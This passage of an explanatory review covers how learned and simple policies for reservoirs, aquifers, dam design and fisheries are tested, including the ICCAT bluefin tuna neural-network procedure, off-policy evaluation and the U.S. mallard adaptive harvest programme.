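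In a second experiment, a large language model read weather alerts and official notices and adjusted the weights of the three rules. During seven disruptive events in 2024, performance fell by 8.3 percent with the language model and by 24.7 percent with the baselines. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the model relied on templates prepared in advance for droughts, floods and normal conditions. A simple program that switched to the flood template after every storm warning might have achieved much of this improvement, and would be easier for an operator to check.

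MARLIN's comparisons include neither EMODPS nor the rules that operators use, so they show that coordination improves RL on this network, but not that RL is the best way to manage it.

Some researchers build knowledge about reservoirs into the algorithm. When a reservoir is full, any further water spills, so one more unit of storage is worth nothing. *Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning for Hypercube State Spaces via Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2026) trains the value network to satisfy a condition of this kind at the edges of each reservoir's range. On an artificial chain of five reservoirs, this produced smoother and more plausible policies but only slightly better final performance.

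### Pumping from an aquifer

Groundwater managers may wait much longer to see the effect of a decision. Suppose that a permanent increase in pumping will eventually lower the water table by 10 metres, and that each year the water table moves 2 percent of the remaining distance. After five years it has dropped by just under 1 metre, which a few wet winters could hide. It takes 34 years to drop by 5 metres. If the manager then returns to the old pumping rate, the water table will still be 1.8 metres too low 50 years later.

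Such slow responses also make long-run predictions hard to check. *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Groundwater Modeling* (2026) uses machine learning, but not RL, to predict water levels and then looks for safe pumping rates. The analysts changed pumping by −20, −10, +10 and +20 percent, and fed each prediction back into the model to produce the next one. They counted a level as risky if it fell within the lowest 10 percent of levels in the training data.

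For one well, neither of two models predicted a problem at pumping rates up to 1.2 times the current rate. The analysts tested no higher rates, so this result does not establish a safe limit. The threshold used to define risk is also unreliable if an aquifer has been falling throughout the record, because its lowest levels are the most recent ones, and the threshold reflects the current water table rather than a safe level.

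*MARLP* (2024) is about controlling agricultural aquifer recharge, in which farmers flood their fields so that water soaks down to the aquifer.

### Building for a climate that nobody knows yet

Engineers have to choose the size of a dam before they know how the climate will change the river over the dam's lifetime, which may be 100 years. Fletcher, Lickley and Strzepek (2019), in *Learning about climate change uncertainty enables flexible water infrastructure planning*, compare fixed designs with flexible ones that engineers can alter later. They argue that existing planning methods leave out the chance to learn from new climate observations.

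Suppose a large dam costs 100. A smaller one costs 80, with foundations strong enough for engineers to raise it later for another 60. There is a 50 percent chance that the climate will become dry enough to require the larger size, and planners will know by year 30. With a yearly discount factor of 0.97, spending 60 in year 30 costs 24 in today's terms. Starting with the smaller dam therefore has an expected cost of 80 + 0.5 × 24 = 92, which is 8 less than building the large dam at once. Starting small is cheaper as long as the chance of a dry climate is below about 83 percent.

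Part of that saving disappears if the response is slow. Suppose raising the dam takes ten years, and in a dry climate water shortages cost 3 a year in the meantime. This adds about 5 to the expected cost of the flexible plan and reduces the saving from 8 to less than 3.

The saving also depends on how quickly planners can detect a change in inflow. If yearly inflow has a standard deviation of 30 percent of its average, the test used earlier for fish recruitment would need about 14 years to detect a lasting fall of 20 percent and about 56 years to detect one of 10 percent. These figures assume an abrupt change and a precisely known earlier average, so planners would usually have to wait longer. By year 30, they could probably recognise a severe change but not a moderate one.

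Credit assignment is easy in this kind of problem because planners make only one or two large decisions in a century. One can solve the example above by hand with dynamic programming. The difficult part is choosing probabilities for climates that nobody has observed.

Planners can also express a flexible plan as a simple rule with a trigger. *A yearly maximum sea level simulator and its applications* considers a settlement near Stockholm that might one day need a sea wall. The simulated authorities decide to build once the average sea level has risen by a set amount, and the wall starts to protect the settlement ten years later. The analysts ran 100 million simulations of the years 2021 to 2100 under a scenario of very high emissions, to see how the trigger affects the risk of flooding. This is direct policy search with a single parameter, the trigger, which has to allow for the ten-year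 delay. If the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year, it will rise another 10 centimetres before the wall is ready, so the trigger has to be at least 10 centimetres below the level that planners want to avoid.

Valente and Pinho (2025), in *Adaptive Planning Approaches for Coastal Climate Adaptation*, note that researchers have tested adaptive approaches in several cases, but that coastal planners still rarely use them in practice.

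## Tests outside the training simulator: rival models and recorded data

Analysts can test a learned policy in other models, or against records from the real system, to check whether it works only in its training simulator. Fisheries scientists have the most practice with rival models, because management strategy evaluation (MSE) involves testing every candidate rule in many simulated fisheries.

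### How management strategy evaluation works

*Evaluating Atlantic bluefin tuna harvest strategies that use conventional genetic tagging data* (2023) sets out the parts of an MSE, which run in a loop:

1. The operating model contains the true state of a simulated stock.
2. An observation model produces the data that scientists would collect from that stock, including errors.
3. The candidate procedure receives only those data and calculates a catch limit.
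4. An implementation model turns the limit into an actual catch, which can differ from it if fishers exceed their quota.
5. The operating model removes the catch, simulates growth and breeding, and starts the next round.

A management procedure affects the data it later receives, and a test on a fixed set of data would miss this effect. In the tagging study, scientists release marked fish and count how many turn up in the catch. Heavier fishing recovers more marked fish, which makes the next estimate of the fishing rate more precise.

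Analysts run the loop for several simulated decades, repeat it with different random events, and summarise the results. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) used MSE to choose a procedure for Atlantic bluefin tuna, whose large eastern stock mixes with a much smaller western one. ICCAT's *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE* (2022), the guide for the final decision, lists four objectives. In these objectives, the target stock is the spawning stock that would support the maximum sustainable yield at current recruitment.

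- **Status:** at least a 60 percent chance that the stock is at or above its target in year 30, with fishing no heavier than the sustainable rate
- **Safety:** at most a 15 percent chance that the stock falls below 40 percent of its target at any time in years 11 to 30
- **Yield:** a high average catch over 10 and 30 years
- **Stability:** small changes from one catch limit to the next

These percentages are shares of simulated futures, so they depend on which operating models the analysts include. In 5 of the 48 bluefin models, the western stock starts close to the safety limit. When ICCAT's scientists retuned one procedure to aim for a 10 percent risk instead of 15 percent, its average western catch over 30 years fell from 2,360 to 710 tonnes. With a different mix of models, the same reduction in risk would have lowered the catch by a different amount.

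Analysts place the most plausible operating models in a *reference set*, which developers use to tune and rank their procedures. Less likely but important cases go in a *robustness set*, which shows where a procedure might fail. ICCAT's *Report of the 2022 Intersessional Meeting of Bluefin Tuna MSE Technical Sub-Group* (2022) describes MSE as mainly a stress test, not a forecast, and adds that a robustness test need not be pass or fail.

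A management strategy evaluation (MSE) resembles a held-out test in machine learning only if the developers have not already tuned their procedures on the models used to test them. They have already tuned them on the models in the reference set. This became a serious concern when one of the candidate procedures for bluefin tuna was a neural network.

### A neural network for bluefin tuna

In *Training an A.I. CMP for Atlantic Bluefin Tuna*, Carruthers (2021) trained two neural networks, one for each side of the Atlantic, for a candidate management procedure (CMP). Each network estimated the total weight of fish aged three or older in its area. The procedure then multiplied the estimate by a fixed harvest rate to get the catch limit.

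This was supervised learning, not RL, because the networks never chose a catch or received a reward. The simulator supplied the true weight of fish in every example, and training reduced the error in the networks' estimates.

To produce the examples, Carruthers simulated nine simple policies, each combining a low, medium or high harvest rate in the West with a low, medium or high rate in the East. Each policy ran 48 times in each of 96 operating models, giving 41,472 projections. Carruthers took one random year from each projection so that the examples would be independent.

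Every example had 57 inputs. Thirteen indices of abundance, such as larval surveys and catch rates, supplied four numbers each: the current level, the average level so far, and the trends over the first four and first six simulated years. The other five inputs were the recent and average catches in each of the two areas and the year number. Each network had two hidden layers of 24 units and 2,017 parameters in total.

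On about 2,000 examples that Carruthers kept out of training, the typical error was about 13 percent in the East and 18 percent in the West. That is good evidence against ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises its examples. But the test examples came from the same 96 operating models and the same nine policies as the training examples.

Carruthers (2021), in *Updated CMP Results Following Second Round of CMP Refinements*, compared the procedure with conventional ones. The two strongest were BR, which sets catches in proportion to an average of the indices, and TC, which estimates the weight of fish with a simple formula and applies a constant harvest rate. Developers tuned all three so that the stocks would end at similar sizes. The table gives medians across all the operating models:

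| Procedure | Yearly catch in the West (tonnes) | Yearly catch in the East (tonnes) | Western stock after 30 years (target = 1) | Eastern stock after 30 years (target = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BR | 2,110 | 36,440 | 1.00 | 1.55 |
| TC | 2,240 | 38,170 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| Neural network | 2,400 | 40,370 | 1.03 | 1.58 |

The comparison with TC is the most useful, because both procedures apply a constant harvest rate to an estimate of the stock. Under the neural network, catches were 7 percent higher in the West and 6 percent higher in the East, and slightly more fish remained. Better stock estimates probably explain part of this gain. Higher catch limits may explain some of the rest, since the neural network could set catches of up to 4,000 tonnes in the West and 50,000 in the East, compared with 3,000 and 45,000 for TC.

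The neural network was also better at matching catches to the fish available. It allowed large catches in productive operating models and small ones in unproductive models, so the final stock sizes varied less. In one group of models, recruitment in the East was much lower from the start. The neural network cut catches there very quickly, while the conventional procedures took several years to detect the problem.

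The neural network also kept catches too low for too long in the unproductive models. In some models where recruitment shifted in year 10, the stock was still declining many years later, and Carruthers judged the network riskier there than BR or TC.

### Training on the futures used for judging

Carruthers warned that the neural network had "an unfair advantage" because its training examples covered the full range of futures in which ICCAT would judge it, though with different random events. Those futures were only meant to represent wider possibilities. For example, the shift in year 10 stood for any lasting change in recruitment, which in the real ocean could come in year 20. A procedure that had adapted to a shift in year 10 might therefore do well in the MSE but manage the real fishery badly.

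The 41,472 projections do not help with this problem, because the shift comes in year 10 in all of them. Running more would only add more random good and bad years.

The networks received the number of the year and the early trend of each index, so a network could learn that a certain early pattern, followed by year 10, means a change in recruitment. Carruthers points out that nobody programmed any knowledge of the scenarios into the networks, and that they learned only to estimate the weight of fish. Training can still produce such a shortcut without anyone intending it.

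People who design simple rules can overfit in the same way, although a rule with a few parameters has less room to overfit than a network with thousands. At one stage TC limited western catches for its first 15 years, a precaution that made sense only for a shift in year 10, and Carruthers later removed it. Developers had presented results for 28 procedures by December 2020, and in the following months they refined the leading ones twice, checking them against the same models.

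Carruthers proposed using an independent set of operating models to detect overfitting. These models could include, for example, a recruitment shift in year 20 or a natural death rate between the values used in training.

### Why ICCAT chose another procedure

By July 2022, ICCAT's scientists had updated the operating models and six procedures remained. An ICCAT paper for that month's meeting, also titled *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE* (2022), reports that the neural network performed well on several measures but had difficulty meeting the safety and status objectives. It also reports that the network's catch limit had no clear relationship to the index values.

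The shortfall must have been small. According to ICCAT's *Third Intersessional Meeting of Panel 2 on Bluefin Tuna MSE* (2022), all six procedures met the safety objective at the default tuning, and all met or nearly met the status objective.

Carruthers's own analysis supports the complaint about clarity. When Carruthers varied one input at a time, a rise in a Portuguese trap index could raise or lower the estimate of eastern fish, depending on the other data. This behavior may be correct, because the two stocks mix and the same index value can have different causes, but it would be hard to explain to a fleet whose quota had just fallen after a good year.

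The neural network was no longer a candidate by September. Its developer had stopped supporting it because it performed no better than the four remaining procedures, according to the October guide. BR ranked first among those four, whether ICCAT required a 60 or a 70 percent chance of a healthy stock. The managers then narrowed the choice to BR and a Canadian procedure, FO, and many members preferred BR, according to ICCAT's *Report of the Fourth Intersessional Meeting of Panel 2 on Bluefin Tuna* (2022). In November ICCAT adopted its first management procedure for bluefin, NOAA Fisheries reported.

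The advantage disappeared because the conventional procedures had improved and the objectives had changed. The 2021 comparison matched procedures on the median final stock, while the final round also penalised unusually low stocks. Continued declines in a few operating models would hardly affect the median, but they could easily breach a safety limit.

ICCAT's stated reasons for the neural network's withdrawal do not include failure in futures it had not been trained on. In May 2022 the technical group worried that some procedures might score too well because their designers knew the reference set thoroughly, although its consultant had found no evidence of this in any candidate. The group planned to compare results on the robustness set after identifying the best performers, and by September the neural network had been withdrawn. The withdrawal therefore shows that simpler rules could match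 the network on familiar futures, but it leaves Carruthers's warning untested.

Another candidate, PW, went through something close to a held-out test. ICCAT's *Report of the 2022 Eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean Bluefin Tuna Data Preparatory* (2022) describes how analysts tuned it with and without the models in which recruitment shifts in year 10. The results were nearly identical, which suggests that PW did not depend on being tuned on those models. This is reassuring for a simple rule with few settings, but it is weak evidence about a neural network that receives the year as an input.

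### Learning from old catches

Offline RL uses recorded data instead of a prebuilt simulator. In *MOOR*, Ju, Kurniawati and colleagues fit a model to a record of catches and fishing effort, then compute a policy for that model.

Their model predicts next year's stock from this year's stock B and fishing effort e:

B′ = ρKB/((ρ − 1)B + K) − qeB

The first term is the stock after growth. K is the carrying capacity, and ρ is the factor by which a very small stock would multiply in a year without fishing. The second term is the catch, where q is the share of the stock that one unit of effort removes. The algorithm searches for the values of ρ, K, q and the starting stock that best reproduce the recorded catches. A planning program then solves the fitted model as a POMDP, because the manager sees catches but not the stock.

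The records were also simulated. Ju and colleagues generated 50 years of data for each of three stocks, with random effort and no errors in the recorded catches. They scored every policy in the true model, which is a stricter test than scoring it in the fitted one:

| True growth factor ρ | Fitted K (true value 10,000) | Fitted q (true value 0.005) | Score of the policy from the fitted model | Score of the policy from the true model |
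|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 9,986 | 0.0050 | 12,949 | 12,818 |
| 2.0 | 10,914 | 0.0045 | 33,667 | 34,860 |
| 3.0 | 9,987 | 0.0050 | 56,201 | 56,178 |

For the middle stock, the fitted model's capacity was about 9 percent too high and its catchability 10 percent too low. These errors largely cancelled out in the predicted catches, and the policy lost only about 3.4 percent. The other two policies did as well as those from the true models.

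However, the policies had to go far beyond the data, which contained neither the best long-run effort nor the stock size it produces. Recorded effort averaged 10 units, which removed about 5 percent of the stock a year. For the middle stock, the escapement condition f′(B) = 1/γ gives a best long-run effort of about 90 units. At recorded effort, that stock would have grown from 5,000 towards 9,000, whereas the best policy holds it near 3,800.

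The extrapolation succeeded because the fitted model had the same form as the true one. If the real stock were prone to collapse below 4,000, the 50 years of records would not have shown it, and the method would have recommended much the same fishing. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm can recover four parameters from clean data. A useful next test would generate the records from a different growth equation and add errors to the catches.

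### Scoring a new policy on old decisions

Analysts can also use records to estimate how a finished policy would have performed. This is called *off-policy evaluation* because a different policy produced the data.

The standard way to evaluate a new policy from recorded data without a model of the fish is *importance sampling*. Suppose past managers chose between a low and a high catch limit each year by tossing a coin, and the new policy would choose the high limit 70 percent of the time. The analyst multiplies a record's weight by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 for each year with a high limit and by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for each year with a low one. The average of the weighted rewards is then an unbiased estimate of what the new policy would earn.

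The trouble is that the weight is a product with one factor for each decision. After many years, a few records have enormous weights and the rest count for almost nothing. The next table shows roughly how many records would carry as much information as one record collected under the new policy:

| How often the new policy chooses the high limit | 10 yearly decisions | 30 yearly decisions | 50 yearly decisions |
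|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 70% | 4.4 | 86 | 1,670 |
| 90% | 141 | 2.8 million | 55 billion |
| Always | 1,024 | 1.1 billion | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

Alberta's 30 or so walleye lakes could provide one record each. Together, these would be enough for a rough estimate of the 70 percent policy over ten years, but not over 30.

Testing a policy on recorded data is even harder because real managers do not choose their actions at random. Weighting the data cannot correct for an action they never took, such as a closure.

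Records are more useful for judging small changes to a rule. If a new rule makes the same choice as the old one in 25 years out of 30, the factors for those years are all 1 and only the other five decisions affect the weight. An agency could also make its records more informative by varying its decisions slightly at random and recording the probability of each choice.

Analysts can avoid the enormous weights by fitting a model or a value function and using it to predict the new policy's results. The estimate then varies less, but it includes any errors in the fit, which can add up over a long horizon. *Doubly robust* methods combine a fitted value function with importance weights that correct its errors. They help when the fitted function is accurate, although the corrections still depend on the same long products.

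### Replaying the past

Reservoir analysts can use records more easily because they can replay past inflows, as in the test of PPO on 13 years of Lake Como data. A replay needs only a water balance, which is far better understood than the growth of a fish stock.

A replay still covers only one sequence of weather. Thirteen years have only about a 12 percent chance of including a once-in-a-century drought, and even the full 65-year record has only a 48 percent chance. A replay also assumes that people would have behaved the same way under a different policy. If a new policy supplied water more reliably, farmers might plant crops that need more of it, and the recorded demand would then be too low.

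Replaying a fishery's past also requires a model of the fish. Analysts can use past data to estimate how many more or fewer young fish the stock produced each year than is normal for its size. They then rerun the same good and bad years with different catch sizes.

*Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* used this kind of counterfactual replay to compare four policies on its three stocks. Two aimed for a target fishing rate, either fixed or updated as productivity changed. The other two also linked the rate to stock size, again with fixed or updated settings.

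The gains in both fish and catches came from the updated rule that responded to stock size. An earlier study had found that constant targets were better for conservation, so the result does not always hold. According to the 2026 study, updating helps most when changes in productivity are strong and last for decades, and when managers respond quickly. A fixed rule is better when the changes are weak compared with ordinary yearly variation, or when the assessment takes a long time.

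Suppose ten good years alternate with ten bad ones. A rule that responds two years late has the wrong setting 20 percent of the time. With a delay of five years it is wrong half the time, and with a delay of ten years it is always wrong.

Such a replay assumes that a bad year would have been equally bad with more fish in the water. Suppose a stock of 100 tonnes produced 40 percent fewer young than normal. The replay applies the same 40 percent shortfall to a stock of 200 tonnes. If the shortfall occurred because predators ate most of the young of a depleted stock, lighter fishing would have avoided some of the loss, so the replay would understate its benefit.

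Hindsight can also make an adaptive rule look too good. Scientists estimate a year's productivity more accurately once they have seen that year's fish grow up, so a fair replay should give the rule only the estimates managers could have had at the time.

### Designing a fair test

A fair test of a learned policy needs models that differ in structure from the training models, and the analysts should choose them before training begins. New random seeds are not enough. The changes should target shortcuts that the policy could have learned:

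| Change in the test models | Weakness it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Recruitment shifts in year 5, 20 or 30, or never | The policy relies on a date |
| Natural death rate lies between the trained values | The policy recognises particular models |
| Crowded fish grow more slowly | The policy mistakes small old fish for young ones |
| Depleted stocks recover slowly or not at all | The policy fishes too heavily after an error |
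| A survey stops, or its accuracy drifts | The policy depends on a single index |

Changing the date of the shift would be the easiest test to run on the bluefin network, and probably the most informative. Analysts could run it with and without the year as an input to the network. If removing the year hardly affected results in the familiar futures but greatly improved them when the shift came in year 20, the network had been relying on the year.

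For a fair comparison, the simple rules need the same data and catch limits as the learned ones, and a comparable amount of tuning. A good baseline for the bluefin network would be a linear regression on its 57 inputs, which has 58 parameters. The same fixed harvest rate could be applied to both models' estimates, so that any difference in results would come from the network's greater flexibility. For the walleye rule that produced more trophy fish, the baseline would be the two-number rule based on mean weight.

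Comparing a rule with ideal management also shows how much room there is for improvement. The bluefin tagging study found that rules based on tagging data did not do substantially worse than ideal management with perfect information about the stock. When a simple rule comes that close to the ideal, a neural network can add little, and its extra risk is harder to justify.

Analysts should report the result for each held-out model separately, because a good average can hide a collapse. They also need to test many different model structures. If a policy avoids collapse in all of ten independently chosen structures, its failure rate across similar structures could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If it avoids collapse in all of 48, that upper limit falls to 6 percent. Repeated random runs of a single structure do not count as separate structures.

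Ideally, a different team would build the held-out models and run the test only once. If the developers see the scores and retune their policy, those models have become training data, and the next test needs new ones.

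## Field experiments in adaptive management

Even a carefully built set of test models includes only the possibilities that somebody thought of, but a field experiment can reveal others. Adaptive management makes such experiments part of ordinary decisions. In 1976, the ecologists Carl Walters and Ray Hilborn described fishing as an adaptive control problem, and C. S. Holling's *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978) applied similar ideas to environmental management generally. Walters's *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986) later became the standard text.

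### Passive learning and probing

Passive managers take the action that looks best and learn only incidentally, while active managers sometimes *probe*, choosing an action partly to learn from it.

RL algorithms also need to try actions that do not look best, which researchers call *exploration*. A simple algorithm might act randomly in 5 percent of its steps. Chapman and colleagues compare active management to training an RL policy, and passive management to evaluating one, during which the policy stays fixed. The second comparison is loose because passive managers update their models. They are more like an algorithm that learns from every step but never explores.

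An algorithm that destroys a simulated fish stock can start another episode, but a manager has only one stock, which may never recover. Fishers also pay for every experiment, and random exploration would waste most of that money. A manager therefore needs to choose the experiment that best distinguishes between the plausible models.

### A Bayesian update over six years

We can reuse two models from the forecast-trap example, again ignoring discounting. The best policy is to leave 500 tonnes under the large-stock model (r = 0.5, K = 1,000 tonnes) and 300 tonnes under the small-stock model (r = 0.7, K = 600 tonnes). Suppose the large-stock model is true, surveys are exact, and random variation in growth moves the next year's stock up or down by about 10 percent.

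Bayes' rule updates the odds between the models after each survey:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the count under the large-stock model / probability under the small-stock model)

If the manager leaves 500 tonnes, the large-stock model predicts a stock of 625 tonnes and the other model predicts 558. A count of 664 tonnes is 0.6 standard deviations above the large-stock prediction and 1.7 above the other, measured on a log scale. That count is 3.7 times as probable under the large-stock model, so if the two models started with equal weight, the large-stock model's weight rises to 79 percent.

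The weights then determine the harvest. If w is the weight on the large-stock model, the passive manager chooses the escapement S that maximises the expected yearly catch:

w × 0.5S(1 − S/1,000) + (1 − w) × 0.7S(1 − S/600)

The answer is 360 tonnes at equal weights, 426 when w is 80 percent and 478 when it is 95 percent. The next table compares this manager with one who leaves 500 tonnes every year as a probe. Both start with equal weights and have the same good and bad years:

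| Year | Stock compared with its expected size | Passive manager leaves (tonnes) | Passive manager's weight on the true model | Probing manager's weight on the true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6% | 360 | 56% | 79% |
| 2 | −10% | 370 | 48% | 69% |
| 3 | +9% | 357 | 56% | 92% |
| 4 | −3% | 371 | 55% | 94% |
| 5 | +4% | 369 | 60% | 98% |
| 6 | −6% | 378 | 56% | 98% |

After six years, the passive manager has learned almost nothing. At an escapement of 360 tonnes, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 63 years of typical data, compared with about five years at 500 tonnes.

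If the large-stock model is true, the probe's policy of leaving 500 tonnes is the best one. If the small-stock model is true, the probe yields 58 tonnes a year, while the passive manager would catch 101. With equal weights on the two models, the probe reduces the expected catch by about 16 tonnes a year for six years, and by a further 40 tonnes on average because extra fish are left in the water afterwards. Knowing the right model then raises the expected catch by about 7 tonnes a year. At that rate, the probe makes up for the lost catch about 26 years after it starts, provided that it identifies the right model and the passive manager stays near 360 tonnes.

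Discounting the future more heavily can turn the probe's net gain into a loss. With a yearly discount factor of 0.97, the same six-year probe gains about 44 tonnes in present value, but with 0.95 it loses about 51. Stopping the probe as soon as the evidence is clear would sacrifice fewer tonnes.

Leaving more fish carries little risk of collapse, but a probe that fishes harder could destroy the stock. In this example, knowing the right model raises the average yearly catch from 108 to 115 tonnes, so a probe with more than about a 6 percent chance of destroying the stock would lose more catch on average than that knowledge could add.

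### The mallard programme

The longest-running example of formal adaptive management is the regulation of duck hunting in the United States. Since 1995, the Fish and Wildlife Service has chosen each season's rules from a short list. In 2002, the options for the Mississippi Flyway, one of four migration corridors used as management regions, ranged from a 20-day season with a limit of three ducks a day to a 60-day season with a limit of six. Each year the Service calculates the best option under the current weights on its population models, predicts the next spring's population with every model, and updates the weights after the count.

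*Adaptive Harvest Management* (Johnson, 2001) describes the four models of midcontinent mallards with which the programme started. Two models treated hunting deaths as *additive*, meaning that they come on top of natural deaths. The other two treated them as *compensatory*, meaning that fewer ducks die of other causes when hunters shoot more. Within each pair, one model assumed that reproduction falls strongly as the population grows (strong density dependence), and the other that it falls only weakly. Each model began with a weight of 25 percent.

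After one year, the combined weight of the compensatory models fell from 50 percent to less than 0.01 percent. By 2001, the model with additive deaths and strong density dependence had 97.5 percent of the weight. The programme appeared to have settled an old argument among duck biologists in six years.

It had not. Johnson (2002), in *Adaptive Harvest Management*, reports that estimates of survival and reproduction made predicted populations 11 percent too high on average. All four models shared this bias, so the one that forecast the least growth came closest to the counts. The updating method had also left out some sources of prediction error, which made the weights move too fast. When the Service corrected both problems and revised the models, the weights for the same year looked completely different:

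| Hunting deaths | Density dependence | Weight for 2001, old method | Weight for 2001, revised method | Best season under the revised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Strong | 97.5% | 8.6% | Depends on duck and pond numbers, fairly liberal |
| Additive | Weak | 2.5% | 45.7% | Depends on duck and pond numbers, most cautious |
| Compensatory | Strong | 0.001% | 5.2% | Always liberal |
| Compensatory | Weak | 0.001% | 40.5% | Always liberal |

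The fish example shows how much an understated error matters. If the passive manager had assumed 3 percent noise rather than 10 percent, the first year's count would have raised the weight on the large-stock model to 93 percent instead of 56 percent.

The reversal did not change the recommended season, which was liberal in 2001, with 8.7 million mallards, and again in 2002, with 8.5 million. The programme had drawn the wrong conclusion about why ducks die, but Johnson explains that past regulations were still in line with the number of ducks because the favoured model's low growth forecasts had offset the bias.

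Johnson also says that the revised forecasts differed from the counts by only 6 percent on average, but forecasts that were too high partly cancel those that were too low in that figure. The average size of the errors, regardless of direction, was 8 percent, and two of the seven forecasts were 18 and 25 percent too low.

### What the mallard weights could and could not learn

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service used the revised models until it replaced them in 2022. By the last update, in 2019, the models with weak density dependence had more than 99 percent of the weight, while those with additive deaths had only 72 percent, according to the Service's report for the 2022 season. At that average pace, the additive models would have reached odds of 20 to 1 in about 2071.

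The difference probably arose because mallard numbers varied naturally, while managers hardly changed the harvest rate. The mallard population ranged from 6.2 to 11.9 million between 1992 and 2023, which created many opportunities for the models' predictions about density dependence to differ. The share of adult males that hunters took stayed between 10 and 13 percent from 1995 to 2001. It averaged 11.3 percent over the liberal seasons of 2002 to 2006, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's 2007 report, and the expected figure for a liberal season in 2025 was still 11 percent. Because hunting varied so little, the Service had the same problem as the passive fish manager, but across a continent.

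The Service did make one notable change in 2002, allowing liberal and moderate seasons to open about a week earlier and close about a week later. It expected the harvest rate for these mallards to rise by about 2 percentage points. The 2007 estimate was a rise of 0.9 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the true effect could have been close to zero. Johnson had warned that a firm answer would need an experimental design, which was probably not feasible. The extension applied to the whole country, so there was no region for comparison.

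In 2022 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service stopped weighing four fixed models and began estimating the effect of hunting directly from counts, the ages of shot ducks and recoveries of leg bands. Its *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2023) gives estimates from data going back to 1974, with 95 percent intervals that exclude zero for both sexes. This is evidence against full compensation, in which a drop in natural deaths offsets all deaths from hunting. The data include the restrictive seasons of 1988 to 1993, so hunting varies more in them than in the years since 1995. They are still not from an experiment, because managers tend to restrict hunting when ducks are already scarce, and whatever made the ducks scarce may also affect their survival.

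### When the choice of model matters

The argument over hunting deaths rarely affected the decision for mallards in the middle of the continent, but it mattered a great deal for the smaller eastern population. With about 1 million eastern mallards in 2002, a liberal season was the best choice under all three models with strong density dependence. Under the three with weak density dependence, the best choice was a closed season in two and a very restrictive season in the other. After six updates, the strong-dependence models had 68 percent of the weight and the weak-dependence models 32 percent, and the Service chose a liberal season. A probe would have been worth far more for this population, because the result could have changed the season from liberal to closed.

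A new model can affect harvest limits more than new data does, as happened with northern pintails. The 2023 survey counted 2.22 million pintails, and the recommended limit for the following season, based on the old models, was one bird a day. In 2024 the count fell to 1.97 million, but the recommended limit rose to three under a new model, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024). Raising the limit creates the kind of contrast that the mallard programme lacks. But because all four flyways changed at once, an unusually dry or wet spring could hide the effect.

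The objective can also change. In 2002, the mallard calculation gave less value to a harvest if the population was likely to end up below 8.8 million. By the 2023–24 season, the aim was simply the largest sustainable harvest over the long term, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Migratory Bird Hunting; Final 2023–24 Frameworks for Migratory Bird Hunting Regulations* (2023). The liberal season at 7.16 million mallards that year therefore reflects different goals as well as better knowledge. The later count also leaves out Alaska's birds.

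Some of the programme's rules limit what managers can learn. In 2003, at the request of the councils that represent the states in each flyway, the Service agreed not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards. It later lowered the threshold to 4.75 million when it removed Alaska's birds from the count. The rule gave hunters more predictable seasons, but it prevents the Service from closing the season above the threshold, which would be the strongest test of how hunting affects the population.

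Learning also depends on surveys. The pandemic stopped the main survey in 2020 and 2021, so the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service could not update the weights and had to use a predicted population for 2021. The prediction's standard error was 1.43 million, about five times that of the 2019 count. Decisions now also lag further behind the counts. In 2001 the spring count informed the season that autumn, whereas the Service's *Waterfowl Population Status Report 2026* (2026) supplies data for the 2027–28 season.

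Mallard numbers fell from 11.9 million in 2016 to 6.2 million in 2023, then rose to 6.6 million in 2024. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* reports that several scientists and biologists blame drought and wetland loss for declining duck numbers, and that the Service is expected to recommend liberal seasons again for 2027–28. Large swings at a nearly constant harvest rate suggest that something other than hunting drives them. But they cannot show how many more ducks there would be after several years of lighter hunting, because nobody has tried that under this programme.

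### Experiments on rivers

On the Tallapoosa River in Alabama, the United States Geological Survey spent nearly a decade adjusting flows from a hydropower dam and monitoring the results. Chapman and colleagues classify this as passive learning. The monitoring covered several species and ecological indicators, but the formal model included only three river states and four possible flow patterns. People still disagree about how to maintain suitable water levels and temperatures for fish while also providing for recreation.

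In the spring of 1996, the Bureau of Reclamation released 45,000 cubic feet of water a second from Glen Canyon Dam for seven days to see whether an artificial flood would rebuild sandbars downstream. It did, but much of the sand came from the riverbed and existing bars, and the gains soon eroded. Managers timed the floods of November 2004 and March 2008 to follow periods when tributaries had delivered fresh sand. After the 2008 flood, young rainbow trout survived unexpectedly well. This was not entirely welcome, because trout compete with the endangered humpback chub and eat its young.

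*Surprise and Opportunity for Learning in Grand Canyon* (Melis, Walters and Korman, 2015) reviewed the programme and concluded that none of its large experiments had yet given a clear answer about how to manage the river, but that the surprises had taught scientists a lot. The sandbar result is more convincing than the trout result because the flood moved the sand within days. The trout result took longer to appear, and scientists had no similar canyon without a flood for comparison. The experiment could reveal the trout problem even if no model included trout, which is an advantage over testing a policy in simulators.

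### A fishery divided into zones

Fisheries scientists had a better basis for comparison on Australia's North West Shelf. Under heavy trawling, valuable snappers and emperors had become scarcer, while less valuable fish had become more common. Keith Sainsbury and colleagues considered several explanations. One was that the nets were removing sponges and other seabed animals that the valuable fish needed as habitat. If so, reducing the catch while continuing to trawl might not bring those fish back.

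From the mid-1980s, managers closed some zones to trawling and left another open. The valuable fish increased where trawling had stopped and declined where it continued, which supported the habitat explanation. Comparing zones over the same years removes much of the effect of weather, which isn't possible when the experiment covers a single river or a nationwide hunting season. With so few zones, however, some other local difference could have contributed to the result.

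The design suits managers of Alberta's walleye lakes better than foresters, because fish can respond to a closure within a few years. A thinning experiment that runs for a 60-year rotation would end after everyone who started it had retired.

### How often managers really experiment

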